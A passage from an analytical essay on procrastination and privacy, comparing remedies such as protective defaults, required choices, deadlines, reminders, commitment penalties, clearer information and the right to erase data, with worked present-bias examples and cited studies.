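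Presets fail when they annoy people. *A Promise Is A Promise* (Frik, Malkin and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which a third of participants had switched off automatic software updates, and these participants were more likely to have had a bad experience with an update. People would probably also switch off a browser's privacy protections if they broke shopping baskets. Companies can also ask people to give up the preset in return for something they want immediately.

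### A choice on the spot

Requiring people to choose prevents them from putting the decision off until tomorrow. The naive person in the $10 example, who kept making that mistake, therefore opts out even though her self-control has not improved.

Carroll and colleagues studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. The requirement raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with the usual arrangement, in which people stayed out unless they signed up. Within three months of joining the company, employees reached a pattern of saving that would have taken thirty months under the usual arrangement. Because employees under that arrangement did catch up eventually, the result suggests that many who had not signed up wanted to save and were putting it off. A required choice about privacy might produce more hurried answers, because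 a pension matters more to most people than a data broker's file.

The timing of the question also matters, because companies respond to it. *The Timing of Choice-Enhancing Policies* (Murooka and Schwarz, 2018) models a firm that sells an automatically renewing contract. Encouraging customers to choose actively when they sign up can leave people worse off once the firm adapts. Encouraging them at renewal helps more reliably, since that is when people fail to act. The model is about contracts, and no one seems to have tested the idea on data. By analogy, though, a company could ask about data sharing a year after someone joins, when she is no longer in a hurry to get to the service.

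Cookie banners are the result of every company asking for consent at once. The European Commission proposed an article on automatic consent signals that could rid the European internet of these banners, Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, deleted the article in June 2026, and nineteen groups have asked for its return, according to Rijo (2026) in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*.

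Under the negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October, a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and sites could set some advertising cookies without consent, such as those that limit how often a person sees an advertisement (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Browser makers would have no new duty, and none of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

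The four-month rule would reduce repeated requests for consent. Suppose a person wants to refuse cookies but has a 5% chance of accepting each time a site asks, because she is in a hurry. A site that asks on 20 visits a year has a 64% chance of getting her consent at least once. If it can ask only three times a year, the chance is 14%.

Replacing banners with an automatic signal set in the browser would remove nearly all of the repetition and save people several minutes a week, but it would also let them postpone a choice that banners force them to make. A browser could avoid this by asking the question once, when a person first opens it, with both answers one tap away. Neither California's law, as Orrick describes it, nor the Council's position requires this.

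### A deadline

On the last day before a deadline, a naive person faces the same choice as someone who must answer on the spot. With a deadline 30 days away, the person in the $10 example would wait until the last day and lose about $1.50 in benefit, compared with about $157 if there were no deadline. A shorter deadline would reduce the $1.50 loss, but more people would have to decide on a busy day.

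In many settings, someone other than the procrastinator sets the deadline and the penalty. *Incentives for procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) examines the case where that person does not know how hard the task is for the procrastinator on a given day. Waiting is sensible on a hard day, so a harsh penalty for any delay would be wasteful. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the best incentives usually punish delay more heavily as time passes. An employer that requires staff to turn on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) could therefore send a warning in the first week and restrict access in the fourth.

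Deadlines are hard to apply to privacy rights. If people lost the right to delete their data after a month, some procrastinators would act in time, but everyone who forgot, fell ill or had not heard of the rule would lose the right. A false deadline would stop working once people learned it was false.

A regulator could instead create deadlines, so that people lose more by waiting on certain dates. Brokers now process deletions on rolling 45-day cycles, so no particular evening matters to Ruth. Suppose they all collected requests on the same day, once every 45 days. On the last evening before a collection, waiting would save her 17% of $6, or $1.02, if her β is 0.83. It would also lose her 45 days of benefit at 5 cents a day, which would feel like $1.87, so she would fill in the form that night. The daily benefit is the same as before, but she would lose 45 days of it at once instead of one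 day's, which is harder to ignore. People who would have signed up earlier would wait about 22 days longer on average, losing just over a dollar each. The scheme also depends on Ruth remembering the date, and nobody has tried it.

Sign-ups to the platform give a little support to the idea that dates matter. The total was about 325,000 on 10 July, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Together with the totals for mid-May and October, that points to about 3,000 sign-ups a week between mid-May and 10 July, and 19,000 a week from then until October. Deletions began on 1 August, during the second period. Procrastinators signing up once delay began to have consequences would produce such a rise, but so would people who had sensibly waited for August, or news coverage around the date.

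### Reminders, promises and scheduled dates

A reminder helps people who have forgotten a task, but it does not change their present bias (β). A promise adds a penalty for breaking it, even if the penalty is only embarrassment. The closest evidence on both remedies comes from computer security, where people also face the inconvenience now and get the protection later.

Frik and colleagues ran two online experiments in which over 1,000 people said what they would do in an imagined situation. In the first, 300 people pictured a message inviting them to turn on automatic updates. One group could only accept or ignore it. A second group could also set the updates to start a week later, and a third could ask for a reminder in a week. Among people whose computers did not already update automatically, 90.9% of the first group said they would ignore the message, compared with 79.2% of those who could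 schedule the updates and about 34% of those who could ask for a reminder.

The second experiment, with 734 people, covered manual security updates, two-factor authentication and automatic backups. This time, people who wanted a delay picked the date themselves. The table gives the share who chose "Don't ask me again" for two of the tasks. Each figure comes from only 37 to 54 people.

| Task and computer | Could only act now or refuse | Could also ask for a reminder | Could also pick a time |
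|---|---|---|---|
| Security update, Windows | 81% | 39% | 57% |
| Security update, Mac | 60% | 15% | 34% |
| Two-factor authentication, Windows | 70% | 33% | 29% |
| Two-factor authentication, Mac | 64% | 34% | 58% |

Letting people pick a time made no significant difference for two-factor authentication on Macs. For backups, it did not help at all, and the reminder helped only Mac users. Some participants said they had nothing worth backing up, and one thought the message looked like an advertisement, problems that a different date does not solve.

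These figures overstate how well the reminder works. The experiments count people as successes if they don't dismiss the message, so someone who chose "remind me later" every week for a year would count as a success each time. Frik and colleagues recognise this, and they point out that people who commit to a time will all eventually act. That is true of an update, which the computer can install by itself overnight, but not of two-factor authentication, which a person has to set up herself when the time comes.

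The extra options also led some people to delay when they would otherwise have acted at once. In the first experiment, participants who already used automatic updates had to imagine that they did not. When they could only accept or ignore the change, 71.4% chose to turn updates on immediately, compared with 54.8% when they could also schedule it. Nearly a quarter of the people who would have acted immediately therefore seem to have delayed instead. In the second experiment, several participants who could not delay said they chose to act now because they feared they would forget.

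In *Protect Me Tomorrow*, Peer, Frik and colleagues (2024) went on to study what people did as well as what they said. In online experiments with more than 3,000 people, they asked participants to change a compromised password and offered some of them the option to do it later. The offer considerably raised the share willing to change the password eventually, without reducing the share who chose to change it immediately. Most of those who promised to do it later, or asked for a reminder, then changed it. Reminding people of their promise increased the effect further.

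That is better follow-through than in the study by Zou and colleagues, where fewer than half of those who intended to change a leaked password did so. The two groups are hard to compare, because people who name a date or ask for a reminder may be more motivated than people who tick a box about their intentions. But the result suggests that offering a delay is safer than the first experiment by Frik and colleagues implied.

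Frik and colleagues treat people's reluctance as an example of present bias, but the model fits the results poorly. Suppose a naive person with a β of 0.83 must decide whether to do a task now or never, and the task takes $6 worth of trouble. She refuses because of present bias only if the total benefit is between $6 and $7.23. Below that range the task isn't worth doing, and above it she acts. Offering a delay should therefore win over few refusers. It should also lead nearly everyone who would have acted to put the task off, since a naive person prefers tomorrow unless the benefit is more than about $1.23 a day. Peer and colleagues found a large gain from offering a delay and no such loss.

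The results make more sense if the messages arrived at a bad moment. In the update task of Frik and colleagues' second experiment, 83% of the people who chose to delay said the timing was inconvenient. About a third of those who asked for a delay named a condition instead of a time, such as when they had finished using the computer for the day. A person without present bias would ask for the same thing. But the most popular specific time was "tomorrow", which is also what a procrastinator would say. The participants probably included both procrastinators and people who were just busy, and an option to delay helps the busy people most.

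For people who really are procrastinating, a small penalty for breaking a promise to act is enough. If Ruth's β is 0.83 and her $6 form is worth 5 cents a day to her, she gains about 98 cents by putting it off for a day. A penalty of a dollar, due as soon as she misses the date, would be enough to make her act. A fully naive person expects to keep her promise, so she won't pay for such a penalty but won't object to a free one. The best time to offer the penalty is just after she has said she will act tomorrow.

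A penalty that is too small makes matters worse. Suppose Ruth believes that her β will be 0.97. She expects to gain only 13 cents by putting the form off, so she agrees to a penalty of 15 cents an evening, thinking it will be enough. When the evening comes, her real gain is 98 cents, so she pays the 15 cents and waits, and she does the same the next evening. People who partly understand themselves are the most likely to make this mistake. A designer should base the penalty on how people behave rather than on what they think they need.

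### Information

Information helps people who have wrongly decided against a task more than it helps those who keep putting it off. To get a naive person with a β of 0.83 to fill in a $6 form today, an honest message would have to persuade her that each day of delay costs her more than $1.23, and few privacy harms are that large. Since her choice depends on the cost of delay, a warning about the harm of one more month on the brokers' lists should do more to end the delay than a warning about the lifetime harm, if the monthly harm is large enough to matter.

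In the leaked-password experiment, warnings made people more likely to intend to act, but people acted more often only when they also got instructions. Zou and colleagues call the warnings "useful but insufficient". Instructions make acting easier as well as telling people what to do, which may be why they helped.

Telling people how much effort a task takes could be more useful than telling them about the danger. Someone who thinks Ruth's form takes half an hour sees it as an $18 task, and learning that it takes ten minutes cuts that to $6. Frik and colleagues suggest that security messages should say how long a task will take, so that people can plan for it. Letting people see the benefit also helps. The California Privacy Protection Agency's proposed text requires a website to show that it has processed an opt-out signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". A person who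 sees this on one device may think it worth turning on the signal on another.

### Cofone's advice and the advice for procrastinators

In his 2026 article, Cofone argues that the right remedy depends on why people give up their privacy. If they are tempted, the law should offer cooling-off periods, nudges and ways to commit in advance. If they are reacting to a risk they cannot judge, they need clearer information and the freedom to change their minds. He favours the second explanation and warns that presets and nudges may address the wrong problem. His voucher experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but one can still ask which of his proposals would work under either.

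Cofone wants companies to state what they can infer from a person's data, give concrete examples of how they use it, say which other firms receive it and what those firms do with it, and tell people when any of this changes. A short summary in a standard format, like the label on a food packet, would let people compare services quickly. It would help people who do not know the risks. It would also help procrastinators if it appeared while they were choosing, but they could put off reading a notice they had to look up later. Cofone accepts that constant updates could overwhelm individual users, so he suggests a simple version for them and the technical detail for regulators and researchers.

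Cofone's other main proposal is to treat the right to be forgotten as a source of flexibility. European law lets people ask a company to erase their data in certain circumstances. A person who could not judge a risk when she shared her data can use this right to change her mind when she learns more. He would extend the right to what language models write when somebody enters a person's name.

Using the right to erase data takes effort, though, so a procrastinator may never do it. Worse, having the right can lead her to share data she would otherwise have kept. Suppose a shop offers $5 off today for data whose later use will do her 20 cents of harm a week for 40 weeks, or $8 in all. Her β is 0.83, she is naive, and δ is 1. Without a right to erase, the harm feels like $6.64, and she refuses. Now suppose she can have the data erased with $2 worth of effort. She plans to do so next week, which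 brings the later harm and effort to $2.20, so she accepts the discount. Next week, erasing the data costs her $2 and waiting another week feels like $1.83, so she waits, and keeps waiting.

| Person | Without a right to erase | With a right to erase |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Refuses the offer; gains and loses nothing | Accepts and erases a week later; gains $2.80 |
| Naive, with a β of 0.83 | Refuses the offer; gains and loses nothing | Accepts and never erases; loses $3 |

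The right to erase is still worth keeping because it benefits everyone who uses it, but this shows why the effort matters so much. If erasing took 30 cents' worth of effort instead of $2, the naive shopper would do it the following week. A company could also make deletion the default by deleting the data after a set time unless the customer asked it to keep them. California's deletion platform removes most of the effort of erasing, so it should suit Cofone and a believer in present bias equally well, though people can still put off using it.

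Cofone's main objection to commitment is that people shouldn't bind themselves to a choice when they expect to learn more. The objection is sound for choices that can't be undone. But opting out of data sharing is usually easy to reverse, whereas a person can't recall copies of her data that a company has already sold. If she is unsure about the risk, opting out now keeps more options open than waiting does, so she loses little flexibility by promising to opt out on Saturday. The case for commitment is weaker when deletion would destroy something she values, such as a genetic-testing customer's ancestry results.

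The remedies can then be compared under both diagnoses.

| Remedy | Someone who keeps putting it off | Someone who cannot judge the risk | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Acts if the cut is deep enough | Needs less certainty before acting | An easy partial fix replaces the full one |
| One request for many companies | Has a task worth doing, but may still delay it | Need not judge each company | People assume that it covers everything |
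| Protective preset that she can change | Protected without acting | Protected while she learns more | Others put off changing it; annoyance |
| Choice on the spot | Acts if the task is worth it now | May have to guess | Too many questions |
| Deadline | Acts on the last day | May have to choose before she learns more | Forgetful people miss it |
| Reminder or scheduled time | May postpone again, unless the task then runs by itself | Little help, unless it brings news | Some who would have acted now wait |
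| Promise with a penalty | Acts if the penalty is large enough | Little harm if she can reverse the act | Paying the penalty without acting |
| Clearer information | Little help, unless it lowers the effort | Helps most | One more thing to read |
| Right to erase | May never use it | Can correct an earlier choice | Encourages people to share now |

Reducing the effort required, letting people make a single request and setting protective defaults all help under both diagnoses, and a regulator can use them without knowing how many people are procrastinating. Single requests and defaults also spare people from judging every company separately. Anyone who doesn't know why people fail to act should start with these remedies and use more specialised ones when there is evidence that people mean to act and don't.

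Other protections require no action from the individual. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, distinguishes rules that empower people, mostly by requiring companies to get their consent, from rules that protect them whatever they click. European law already requires companies to keep personal data secure and limits their use of it for new purposes. Such rules work equally well for people who procrastinate, forget, misjudge the risk or have never heard of it. But they also bind people who would have chosen differently, which is why he looks for rules that would improve privacy without being "unduly prescriptive". A default setting lets people choose something else, but they have to get round to changing it.
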